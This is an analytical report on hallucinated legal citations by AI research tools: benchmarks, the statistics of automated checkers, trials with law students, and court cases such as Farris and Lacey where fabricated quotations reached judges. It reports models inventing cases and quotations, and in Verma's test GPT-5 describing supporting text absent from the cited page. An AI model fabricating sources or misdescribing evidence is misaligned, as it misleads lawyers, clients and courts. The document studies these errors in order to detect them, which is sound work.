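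Web search made little difference for GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, which hallucinated on 33.5% of legal claims without it and 35.6% with it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate fell from 44.8% to 33.0%. Web search reduced hallucinations much more on medical guidelines, where the rate fell from 74.0% to 48.8% for GPT-5.2 and from 85.6% to 29.2% for Claude.

GPT-5.2's two-point increase on legal claims is too small to mean much, since its rate without search varied by more than that across reasoning settings. It was 28.8% at a low setting, 33.5% at the default and 25.7% at the highest. But the experiment gives no sign that web search helped GPT-5.2 with law.

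The grading rules may be part of the reason. The models had to give pincites where relevant, and the software failed a citation if any detail, including the page, was wrong or impossible to verify. It also failed a claim that the source supported only in part. Free websites often lack the official page numbers of court opinions, so the software may have failed some correct citations because it could not check them. Searching would do little to prevent that. The researchers compared the software with human graders only on claims about research papers, where the two agreed on 87.9% of judgments about content, so its accuracy on legal claims is unknown.

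Hallucinations also became more common as the legal conversations went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, and they often saw a bad citation repeated in a later answer. Testing each question in a new conversation, as the Stanford audit did, would not detect this.

*NitiBench+* comes closer to comparing recent models with and without legal retrieval. Akarajaradwong and colleagues took 500 questions from Thai court decisions and had each of 33 models answer them first without and then with a tool for searching Thai statutes. The tool raised the scores of 27 models and lowered those of six. The best model scored 7.78 out of 10 with the tool. The scores follow a bar exam grading scheme that gives credit for reasoning as well as the right result, so they do not measure how often retrieval prevented a fabrication.

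In a separate experiment, the researchers gave 13 models the correct section of the law, but sometimes in the wrong version. In one question, a woman had died with no husband, children or parents, and her sister claimed a payment from the social security fund. The court refused the claim in 2014 because the law did not include siblings, but a later amendment added them. The same model reached the court's result when given the old text and the opposite result when given the new one.

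Using the current text lowered the average score by 0.45 points out of 10 when an amendment had changed the rule, but not when it had changed only the wording. Checking section numbers would not reveal a problem in either case. Lawyers asking about current law would more often face the reverse problem, a search that returns an old version, but the citation would look just as sound.

### From small collections to commercial databases

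These percentages can't be converted into error rates for CoCounsel Legal or Lexis+ with Protégé. Das and colleagues searched one document at a time, and Butler and Butler in effect did the same. A search of the GDPR alone can't return a law from the wrong country or a case that a later court has overruled. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) describes how standard systems retrieve passages from entirely the wrong document, a serious risk when many legal documents use nearly the same language. A commercial database has millions of documents, so its search can fail in many more ways.

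The GDPR and the civil code are also legislation, so the systems never had to distinguish a court's holding from a party's argument or from a rule the court was rejecting. Misreading cases was the main weakness of the Westlaw tool in 2024, and experiments on legislation probably provide little evidence about whether newer products have overcome it.

Other differences favor the products. They have headnotes and citators, and the newest can search again if the first results are poor, while Das and colleagues used one search and the default instructions. The models they tested are also old by late 2026 standards. Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral were small even when new, and GPT-5 dates from August 2025. The Thai test found almost no invented sections, which suggests that current models make fewer errors of that kind, at least with statutes.

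The comparisons within each experiment are more useful than the percentages, particularly to a firm whose vendor has announced a newer model. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in the E5 systems increased both the claim-level and answer-level rates on both texts, on the generated questions and on the expert's. A vendor that changes its model therefore needs to retest the whole product, even if the new model is better at most other things.

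## Whether software can do the checking

Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions without a failure, but the Stanford researchers graded 202 by hand. Software could grade thousands of answers cheaply, and several of the laboratory experiments already used it. However, software lowers the measured error rate when it misses faults and raises it when it flags sound answers, so readers need to know how often it makes each mistake before trusting the rate.

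### Faults planted in real briefs

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called LePhantomCite to measure how well software can check citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted faults in half of them. They added the 300 model-written case holdings from the study by Dahl and colleagues that they had checked in Westlaw. The 1,300 passages contain 4,499 citations, and 1,107 of these (about a quarter) are faulty.

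The researchers planted faults of all five types on their list. They made non-existent citations by combining invented names for series of law reports with random numbers, and wrong pincites by substituting an earlier page of the same opinion. They had a language model replace a word or two in quotations with synonyms and rewrite holdings to make them wrong.

Five models then had to pick out the faulty passages in 390 of the excerpts, first without tools and then with them. With the tools, a model could take up to 30 steps to look up citations in CourtListener, search inside opinions and search the web. All five found more faults with the tools. GPT-5 did best. Its recall (the share of faulty passages it flagged) rose from 58.2% to 84.4%.

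Its F1 score was only 55.0%. F1 combines precision P, here the share of flagged passages that were really faulty, with recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The result is always closer to the lower of the two, so a checker can't get a high score by flagging everything. GPT-5's recall and F1 score both come from the same 390 excerpts, so together they determine its precision:

P = (F1 × R) / (2R − F1) = (0.550 × 0.844) / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 41%.

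Liu and colleagues report the same precision, 40.8%, so about three in five of GPT-5's alarms were false. The percentages for each type of fault imply that the excerpts contained 314 faults and that GPT-5 found 265 of them. At that precision, it also raised roughly 385 false alarms, or about one per excerpt.

| Type of fault | GPT-5 recall | Gemini 2.5 Flash recall |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 100% |
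| Case name mismatch | 100% | 100% |
| Verbatim misquote | 95.2% | 78.6% |
| Content misrepresentation | 83.2% | 60.3% |
| Incorrect pincite | 52.8% | 18.9% |

The poor results on pincites are partly due to the data, since about a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. A checker with access to Westlaw or Lexis might do considerably better.

The perfect score on non-existent citations may overstate performance, because a citation to a series of law reports that doesn't exist is easier to spot than a plausible invention. The excerpts were also short, with a median of two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. GPT-5 still ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts.

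The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running its models as agents, with the newer Claude Opus 4.8. It had a higher F1 score, 68.8%, because 76.1% of its alarms were right, but it found only 62.8% of the faults. A lawyer about to file a brief might still prefer GPT-5, since a missed fault could lead to sanctions and a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check.

Some apparent false alarms were real errors. GPT-5 flagged more than ten mistakes that the original lawyers had made, such as writing "216 F.3d 659" instead of "276 F.3d 659", and the researchers corrected the answer key.

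### Why false alarms multiply when faults are rare

About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are faulty, far more than in most real documents. In the drafting experiment by Liu and colleagues, for example, fewer than 7% of GPT-5.1's citations were non-existent or mismatched.

This matters because precision depends on how common faults are. Let π be the share of citations that are faulty, s the checker's recall, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of sound citations that it flags. Then

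precision = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)).

If 246 of 1,000 citations are faulty, as in the benchmark, GPT-5 finds about 208 of them. Its precision of 40.8% means it also raises about 301 false alarms on the 754 sound citations, so f is about 40%. If only 20 of the 1,000 are faulty, it finds 17 and raises about 392 false alarms. The table gives the same calculation for both checkers.

| Faulty citations per 1,000 | GPT-5: faults found | GPT-5: false alarms | GPT-5: precision | Claude Code: faults found | Claude Code: false alarms | Claude Code: precision |
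|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 246 | 208 | 301 | 41% | 154 | 49 | 76% |
| 100 | 84 | 360 | 19% | 63 | 58 | 52% |
| 20 | 17 | 392 | 4% | 13 | 63 | 17% |

These figures assume that each false alarm concerns a different citation, but one citation can trigger several because it may come with a page number, a quotation and a statement of the holding. GPT-5 therefore probably flags fewer than 40% of sound citations, though a lawyer would still have about the same number of alarms to look into.

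### The right case at the wrong page

In LePhantomCite, a model can fail because it never finds the opinion. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, removed that difficulty by giving models the text of the cited page or case and asking whether it supported the sentence that cited it. Verma, a researcher at Bloomberg, took real citations from court opinions and briefs and left some unchanged. He changed the others to an unrelated case, another case cited nearby in the same document, or a different page of the right case.

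The table shows five of the 14 model configurations, tested on court opinions.

| Model | Caught: unrelated case | Caught: case cited nearby | Caught: wrong page of right case | Sound citations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 87.5% | 55.5% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |
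| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% |

All 14 models caught nearly every unrelated case, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% of those in briefs. Verma concludes that the models were checking whether the page was on the right topic, and a neighboring page of the same opinion usually is.

One passage cited a securities case involving Donald Trump's casinos for the rule that statements "must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and explained its decision by quoting a sentence about context that is not on that page. For roughly two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted, GPT-5 described supporting text that wasn't there, so a lawyer who read only the explanation would have been misled.

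Many of the citing passages quoted the case directly. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for one of these passages, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time. An ordinary text search for the quotation could have caught most of those errors.

Verma also tried stricter instructions, telling the models to look for quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on topic. GPT-5 then caught 68.8% of the wrong pages in court opinions, up from 55.5%, but it also flagged 16.9% of sound citations, up from 11.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's false-alarm rate rose from 11.9% to 36.4%.

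Some of the altered citations may still have been valid, because a neighboring page can support the same point. Three legal analysts labeled small samples and agreed with the intended labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Even a flawless checker might therefore score below 90%, though still well above 61%. A wrong page number is also a fairly minor error, since the right passage may be only a few pages away. The result is more worrying as evidence that a model can approve a citation without finding any support for it.

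### Claims the opinion does not contain

Models are better at checking a claim when they have the whole opinion and the claim contradicts it. Demir and Canbaz had a language model write 3,396 short claims about 85 decisions of New York's highest court, in the style lawyers use to explain a citation in parentheses. A quarter were supported and half contradicted the opinion, for example by attributing the majority's holding to a dissent. The remaining quarter added something plausible that the opinion didn't contain. Seven models then received each full opinion and classified the claims.

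The models' accuracy ranged from 81% to 97%. On average, they wrongly marked as supported 4.3% of the claims that the opinion contradicted and 15.4% of the claims that it neither supported nor contradicted. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model, made this mistake on 48.8% of the second kind. The hardest claims of this second kind mentioned a relevant precedent that the opinion never cited. The models classified 72% of these correctly on average, and Llama 24%.

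This is a serious weakness in a checker for research tools, because a misgrounded citation often leads to a case that doesn't address the point. A model may also rely on law from its training data when the opinion leaves something out. One opinion upheld a conviction under a numbered section of New York's traffic law, and a claim described the crime as leaving the scene of an accident that caused injury. The description is correct, but the opinion never mentions what the section covers, so Demir and Canbaz counted "supported" as a mistake. Many lawyers would probably accept the description, which suggests that some of the measured errors depend on how strictly the benchmark defines support.

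The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash, also supplied the example claims and apparently wrote the test claims, which may have given it an advantage. The other models' errors are still informative, particularly because the models often failed on different claims. At least three models misclassified each of 290 claims, but only eight claims were misclassified by all seven. Running several checkers and sending their disagreements to a lawyer could catch many errors that a single checker would miss.

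### When the reference database is incomplete

Checking whether a source exists requires a complete list of sources. The LePhantomCite test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as faulty, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 confirmed some of the others elsewhere, for instance by finding opinions that cited the same case.

*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* shows how badly such gaps can distort a published rate. Four language models answered 100 questions about Ukrainian law, and software checked each statute article they cited against a list of articles cited by Ukrainian courts. The first version of the list came from about 33,000 decisions, and 15% to 21% of the models' citations seemed to be fabricated. Checking the same answers against a later version, which came from about 58 million decisions, reduced the apparent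 rate to between 0.1% and 1.1%.

If the list includes a fraction p of all the citations that courts have made, an article that courts have cited k times has a

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance of being on it, assuming that the list is a random sample. The first list had about 0.14% of the citation records in the later one. An article with 100 citations would have had only a 13% chance of appearing on it, while one with 5,000 citations would almost certainly have appeared. The supposed fabrication rate was therefore mostly a measure of how often the models cited less common provisions.

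The researcher looked up all 54 articles that the first list had flagged for a fifth system and found that all were real. The 54 included all six articles of the customs code's chapter on liability for customs offenses. The original result had seemed believable partly because it was close to the 17% to 33% in the Stanford audit, which measured something quite different.

Checking against the larger list flagged only four articles. Two had numbers higher than the last article of the code they were supposed to be in, so the models had invented them. One was real, but no court in the collection had cited it. The researcher could not classify the fourth, which may have been a repealed article. A nearly complete list can catch invented articles, but it can't always tell them from repealed ones. The check also did not distinguish between the four models, because their differences were too small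 to measure with 100 questions.

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis can check American citations against much more complete databases than outsiders can. Anyone who publishes a fabrication rate should therefore state how complete the database they used was and when they searched it.

Citators are also imperfect references. In 2018, Paul Hellyer compared Shepard's, KeyCite and Bloomberg's BCite on 357 instances where at least one of them indicated that a later decision had treated an earlier one negatively. According to LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019), all three indicated negative treatment in only 53, or 15%. Some of the disagreement came from citators reporting negative treatment where there was none, so Hellyer read the opinions to see which labels were right. Shepard's and KeyCite had each missed or mislabeled about a third of the actual negative treatments, and BCite more than two-thirds.

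The sample included four cases that the US Supreme Court had overruled. Each citator mislabeled at least one of these, and one failed to show that three of the four had been overruled. Hellyer's method could not find negative treatments that all three citators had missed, so the true error rates may have been higher. But the treatments that citators missed entirely tended to be in unpublished decisions, which usually matter less.

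The services may well have improved since then. LexisNexis' *Study Confirms Shepard’s® Delivers More Citation Research Analysis Than KeyCite®* (2025) compares how much analysis the two services provide, but more analysis does not necessarily mean fewer errors. A checker that treats a citator's label as the correct answer will repeat the citator's mistakes.

### Correcting a rate for the checker's errors

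A tester who knows how often the checker errs can correct the measured rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. The share of items that the checker flags, m, consists of the faults it catches plus its false alarms:

m = sπ + f(1 − π).

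Solving for the true share of faulty items gives

π = (m − f) / (s − f).

Suppose GPT-5 checks the page numbers in 3,000 citations and flags 450 of them, or 15%. In Verma's test on court opinions, its recall for wrong pages was 55.5% and its false-alarm rate was 11.6%. The corrected rate is

(0.15 − 0.116) / (0.555 − 0.116) ≈ 7.7%,

or about 230 citations. If it had flagged 30% instead, the corrected rate would be about 42%. Doubling the measured rate would thus mean that the true rate was more than five times as high.

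If every page number were right, GPT-5 would still flag about 11.6% of them. When the measured rate is lower than that, the formula gives a negative share of citations, which is impossible. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the formula in a study of reviews of scientific papers, sets negative results to zero.

The correction also adds uncertainty, because the tester has to estimate s and f from items that people have graded. Suppose lawyers grade 400 citations, 100 faulty and 300 sound, and find the same error rates as Verma. The 7.7% then has a margin of about eight points either way, by the formula Lee and colleagues give, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 16%. If the lawyers had instead graded a random 400 of the 3,000 citations, without the software, the margin would have been smaller, at about 2.6 points.

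With a checker that caught 95% of faults and flagged 2% of sound citations, the margin would be about two points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator, here s − f, is small. Dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the other estimates.

The formula still works if the share of faulty items differs between the test and the graded sample, as long as s and f are the same in both. They may change if the faults are of a different kind. GPT-5 found all the non-existent citations in LePhantomCite but only about half of the wrong pincites. A tester who measured its recall on invented cases would badly underestimate the error rate of a product whose faults are mostly wrong pincites. Similarly, a checker calibrated on one company's answers may not be equally accurate on another's.

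*Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied a checker for AI agents that handle transactions, argues that a reported rate of 0% sets no limit on the true rate unless people have also graded some of the output. If a checker is known to catch a share s of the faults and it flags nothing in n answers, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/(ns) instead of 3/n. For 3,000 answers, a checker that caught only a fifth of the faults would raise the bound from 0.1% to 0.5%.

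### What still needs a lawyer

With a complete database, software can usually check whether a case exists, whether its name matches its number and whether a quotation appears on the cited page. A lawyer would mainly need to review the exceptions, such as a quotation the writer altered slightly to fit the sentence.

Lawyers still have to judge whether a case supports what the answer says about it. Verma's test reduces this to a yes-or-no question and leaves out how closely the facts match, whether the court has to follow the case, and whether later decisions have undermined it. Checkers that start from the citations in an answer also can't detect a relevant authority that the answer leaves out.

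Lawyers also have to provide the grades used to test a checker. Lee and colleagues assume that human graders either agree or have a set procedure for resolving disagreements. Even the Stanford graders disagreed on some answers, so a checker's measured error rate will include some disagreements about law.

Testers can combine lawyers and software without assuming that the checker's error rates carry over from another test. They can use the stratified sampling that the TREC organizers used for legal search. Suppose again that the checker flags 450 of 3,000 citations. Lawyers read a random 200 of the flagged ones and find 57 faults, then read a random 200 of the other 2,550 and find eight. Scaling each sample up to its group gives about 128 faults among the flagged citations and 102 among the rest, or 7.7% of all the citations.

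The margin is about 2.5 points, hardly better than 400 randomly chosen citations would give. But the lawyers find 65 faults instead of about 31, which gives the developer about twice as many examples to learn from. The lawyers can't skip the unflagged citations, because in this example those contain 44% of the faults.

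## Trials with lawyers and law students

In the tests described so far, people read the tools' answers only to grade them. A lawyer who uses a tool to write a memo or brief may catch its errors, pass them on or add new ones. To learn which errors end up in the finished work, researchers have to give people realistic tasks and examine what they hand in.

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested a retrieval-based legal tool with law students. The students worked faster and mostly better with AI, and those using the retrieval tool handed in about as many hallucinations as those using no AI. But there were so few hallucinations that the trial can't show whether the tool made them more or less common.

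### A trial of Vincent AI and o1-preview

In October and early November 2024, 127 upper-level students from the law schools of Minnesota and Michigan each completed six assignments typical of junior lawyers' work, including writing a persuasive letter, analyzing a complaint and drafting a nondisclosure agreement. Each student did two assignments without AI, two with Vincent AI, which then ran on GPT-4o, and two with o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before answering. The researchers randomly divided the students into three groups and rotated the conditions, so that for each assignment one group used no AI, one used Vincent AI and one used o1-preview.

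According to the trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (AEA RCT Registry, 2024), law professors scored each piece of work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism. The average of the five scores was the measure of overall quality. Students reported their own times. The researchers registered this plan more than six weeks after the trial ended, so the registration gives less assurance than the Stanford audit's preregistration.

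The table combines results from LawSites (2025) with the count for unaided work, which vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) quotes from the study.

| | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on four of six assignments | – | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% |
| Reduction in time, on five of six assignments | – | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% |
| Hallucinations in all the finished work | 4 | 3 | 11 |

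The gains in quality were mostly in clarity, organization and professionalism, though o1-preview also improved the legal analysis on three assignments. Evidence on accuracy was mixed for both tools. The one clear gain was with o1-preview, on an assignment about a single document that the students had in front of them. Because three of the five grades are for presentation, a student's overall score could rise without the work being more correct.

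Schwarcz and colleagues also report that productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five assignments. They define productivity as quality divided by minutes, so work graded 3 after half an hour counts as much as work graded 6 after an hour, even though a supervising lawyer might be able to use only the second.

### What the hallucination counts can establish

If every student finished every assignment, each condition produced 254 completed assignments, and the hallucination rates were 1.2 per 100 assignments with Vincent AI, 1.6 without AI and 4.3 with o1-preview.

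vLex announced that its product hallucinated "even less than" the students. The difference is one hallucination. Assuming that hallucinations occur independently, an exact calculation from counts of three and four puts Vincent AI's true rate anywhere from about a ninth of the unaided rate to more than four times it. The *AI-Powered Lawyering* preprint is more careful than the vendor and describes the two amounts as roughly the same, but even that is only a best guess.

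The evidence that o1-preview leads to more hallucinations is stronger but not conclusive. If o1-preview and Vincent AI were equally prone to hallucination, 14 hallucinations would split at least as unevenly as 11 to 3 about 6% of the time. If o1-preview and no AI were equally prone, 15 hallucinations would split at least as unevenly as 11 to 4 about 12% of the time. The evidence is weaker still if one careless student was responsible for several of the 11. A trial would need about 1,500 assignments in each condition, six times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate from 1.5% to 3%.

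The counts also don't show whether Vincent AI made few errors or made many that the students removed. The researchers may also have missed some errors. Armin Alimardani, who teaches law at the University of Wollongong in Australia, writes in the Law Society Journal that he initially overlooked several plausible errors in his own students' AI-assisted assignments. He found them only when he spent several hours per assignment comparing each claim with its source.

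### When the source is in front of the user

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines more closely how people handle an AI's mistakes. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment. Court staff in Los Angeles have about four minutes to check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. The researchers built an assistant that searches the case file, extracts quotations, confirms that they appear in the file, and recommends whether to find each requirement satisfied. Users see the quotations and can open the page each came from.

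The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without this assistant, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often and spent 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement. That works out to about 37 seconds per requirement with the assistant and 49 without it.

Students using the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly. Much of the gain came from rejecting fewer valid cases. Aided students caught slightly fewer of the 19 defects in the creditor's proof of the debtor's address than unaided students (63% against 68%, a difference of one case).

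Answers are relatively easy to check in this setting. Each is usually a date, an amount or an address somewhere in about 55 pages, and a user who sees the quotation can often verify the answer at once. The commuting answer is harder to check because a lawyer has to decide what a court held and whether that holding governs in Ohio.

Two other experiments support showing people the source text instead of a substitute for it. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints with AI help. Highlighting important passages cut the time students took by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. In *Law or Flaw*, Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek (2026) randomly gave criminal justice undergraduates either an excerpt from a court decision or an AI summary of it. Students with the summary could not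 answer the assignment's questions correctly or fully, because the summary left out too much of the case.

### How often people open the citations

None of these trials reports how often a law student or lawyer opened a cited case. The available figures come from outside law.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate how much they trusted the answers. The researchers randomly gave each person answers with no citations, one or five. Some people's citations were relevant web pages, and others' were pages from earlier participants' questions. Even these random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did, and five citations raised it no more than one.

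People checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). Those who checked trusted the answers less, perhaps because skeptical people check more or because checking revealed the irrelevant pages.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even with that instruction, the students clicked on at most about 12% of the references, and they mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result is close to that of the larger experiment.

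Lawyers probably check more than this, since courts can sanction them for what they file, but the effort may still deter them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data and were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. By contrast, *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who use software that scores defendants' risk, found no sign of over-reliance. But judges have their own views about whom to release, while a lawyer reading about an unfamiliar doctrine may have no view to compare with the answer.

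None of these experiments included Shepard's or KeyCite signals, so they can't show whether a clean citator signal makes lawyers trust a misdescribed case. Researchers could test this by giving lawyers the same wrong answer with and without the signal and recording who opens the case.

### Whether warnings and training help

Besides warning his students, Alimardani had them practice using AI on a law assignment about autonomous vehicles, taught them to verify its output and gave them feedback. Of the 72 students in the course, 28 let him study their work. Entirely invented sources were rare, but several students attributed claims to real sources that didn't support them. One wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove nine of ten cars from urban areas, but the source made that claim about shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city.

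Alimardani's explanation is "verification drift," in which people start out cautious but gradually stop checking as they read polished, mostly accurate passages. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Training did not prevent every error, and because there was no untrained group, we can't tell how many it prevented, if any.

Even students who know the material may do worse work with AI. In a 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota, about 100 law students wrote a memo without AI and then had 20 minutes to revise it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that weaker memos often improved, while stronger ones sometimes got worse. The researchers suspect that AI was replacing careful thought. But no students revised without AI for comparison, and because grades are partly luck, some of the best memos would probably have scored lower the second time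 anyway.

### What full checking costs

Yuvaraj, a legal scholar at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that lawyers' duty to verify AI output will often use up the time AI saves them. He presents this as a hypothesis, without timing data.

Simple arithmetic shows when he would be right. Suppose that a lawyer without AI spends 60 minutes finding cases and 60 minutes writing a memo. With AI, the same lawyer spends 10 minutes on questions and 50 on editing, which saves an hour. If the memo has c citations and checking each takes m minutes, the remaining saving is

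60 − cm.

The table gives the minutes left over. All these inputs are assumptions.

| Minutes to check each citation | 5 citations | 10 citations | 20 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 50 | 40 |
| 3 | 45 | 30 | 0 |
| 6 | 30 | 0 | −60 |
| 10 | 10 | −40 | −140 |

Following a link and finding a quotation may take only a minute. Reading the relevant part of an opinion and checking how later courts have treated it would more realistically take six or ten. At six minutes each, fully checking ten citations takes an hour, which cancels out all the time saved.

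*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on the Canadian legal website Slaw, replies that lawyers have to verify everything anyway, including memos from junior colleagues. The calculation above leaves this out, because it compares a lawyer who uses AI and reads all ten cases with one who works unaided and reads none. If both read the cases, the work takes 180 minutes without AI and 120 with it, so AI still saves an hour.

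The same critique weakens its own reply by observing that many litigators don't read the cases they rely on, and instead work from headnotes or reuse citations from old briefs. For them, checking an AI's citations would be extra work. It seems unfair to count that work against AI, since they should have been reading the cases all along, but they would still notice the extra time.

AI can also create checking that unaided research would not have required. If the tool cites 20 cases where the lawyer would have used ten, reading the extra ten takes another hour, which cancels out the time saved. Replacing three bad citations out of ten, at 20 minutes each, also cancels it out. *Legal Hallucination*, a summary of the research by Liu and colleagues, warns that checking could become more work even if error rates fell, because newer models cite more cases and less familiar ones.

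Some errors also take more work to catch than others. A lawyer commenting on the Slaw critique points out that it can take a long time to establish that a made-up case doesn't exist. That is a problem mainly for users of general chatbots, since a search of a complete legal database settles it quickly. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that a real but misapplied case takes more work, because the user has to read it and compare it with the AI's claim. Retrieval therefore tends to remove the errors that are easiest to catch and leave the ones that require this closer reading.

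Clio, which now owns Vincent AI, says that linked sources often let lawyers review the authority for a claim in seconds. That is believable for a date or an amount, given the 37-second decisions in the default judgment trial, but Alimardani's hours per assignment are a better guide to claims that need interpretation. The time savings in the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues already account for whatever checking the students did, but that may have been much less than reading every case. A trial that required full verification in every condition would resolve much of this disagreement.

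### Checking only some of the claims

A busy lawyer may check a few claims and trust the rest if those pass. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, model this practice for AI-written text in general. They calculate the chance that a whole document is sound after a sample of its claims has passed, and find that the same number of checks provides weaker evidence as the document gets longer.

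A simplified version shows how little a spot check can add. Suppose that 20% of answers contain exactly one false claim and the rest contain none. If the lawyer checks k of an answer's n claims at random and never misjudges one, the chance that an answer is entirely correct after passing is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2(1 − k/n)).

Checking five of 20 claims and finding no error raises the lawyer's confidence that all 20 are correct from 80% to only 84%, because a single error will be among the 15 unchecked claims three times out of four. With 40 claims, the same five checks raise it to 82%. Spot checks work better when errors cluster. A lawyer can also do better than chance by first checking the claims the advice depends on, such as whether the Sixth Circuit decision covers commuting.

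## Errors that reached the courts

The students in the Vincent AI trial submitted work with so few hallucinations that the researchers could hardly compare the tools. Courts have recorded far more, all from real use. These errors got past both the software and the person who filed the document. Some were in filings prepared with products sold to lawyers, but court records can't show how often any product makes such errors.

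### *United States v. Farris*

In a drug case in Kentucky, the trial judge increased John Farris's sentencing level for leading others. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, appealed. According to the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), the appeals judges first suspected the use of AI because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is Thomson Reuters' AI assistant.

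The judges then found three quotations that do not appear in the sources Howe cited for them. He attributed one to the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines and the others to two real Sixth Circuit decisions, *Washington* and *Anthony*. The judges found no similar wording in any relevant authority, so they doubted that Howe had just mixed up his citations.

The briefs also misdescribed both decisions. According to Howe's main brief, the court in *Washington* had reversed an increase like Farris's, but the court had upheld one. The court in *Anthony* did set an increase aside, but under a counting rule that had nothing to do with Farris's appeal, and the defendant had conceded being a supervisor. In the terms used by Liu and colleagues, the errors are three verbatim misquotes and two content misrepresentations. Software that checked only whether the cited authorities exist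 would have missed all five.

Howe admitted that a staff member had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, which he then spent six hours supplementing. He prepared the reply brief the same way. He conceded that AI had produced the three quotations and that he had not checked the draft properly. The file name supports his admission, which makes it more convincing than most. But the court did not establish which CoCounsel feature wrote the draft or whether that feature had searched Westlaw's case law, so the model may have misused opinions it had retrieved or written the quotations without retrieving anything.

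The court held that citing real authorities "does not absolve" Howe, because false quotations and misleading arguments had still reached the judges. It also warned that the risk remains when the tool comes from a trusted legal technology provider, and cited the audit by Magesh and colleagues. The judges removed Howe from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. Farris waited longer for a decision while a new lawyer prepared new briefs.

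### Two cases involving State Farm

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a policyholder's lawyers filed a ten-page brief seeking documents from the insurer. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court appointed to handle such disputes, found that about nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way. At least two of the cited cases did not exist. Wilner's order (C.D. Cal., 2025) includes the lawyers' sworn accounts of what happened.

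One lawyer used CoCounsel, Google's general chatbot Gemini, and Westlaw's AI tool to prepare an outline for a brief. Lawyers at a second firm wrote the brief from it without knowing he had used AI, and nobody at either firm checked his citations. He later listed ten citations that needed correcting, whether or not AI had caused the errors. Two were to cases that appear not to exist, six were to real cases but came with false or misplaced quotations, and two had only a wrong page number.

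He could not tell whether a tool had given him bad information or he had copied it down wrongly. A copying mistake could easily explain a wrong page number, but it is unlikely to explain an invented case. No one established where the invented cases came from, though Gemini may seem the most likely source because he used it for internet research. Wilner blamed the lawyers' reliance on AI tools in general without tracing any error to a particular tool. *Lacey* therefore doesn't establish whether CoCounsel or Westlaw's tool invented a case.

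Wilner wrote that the brief had persuaded him, "or at least intrigued" him, until he looked up the decisions it cited, and that he had almost put the false material into an order. He threw out the brief, denied the client the documents and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100.

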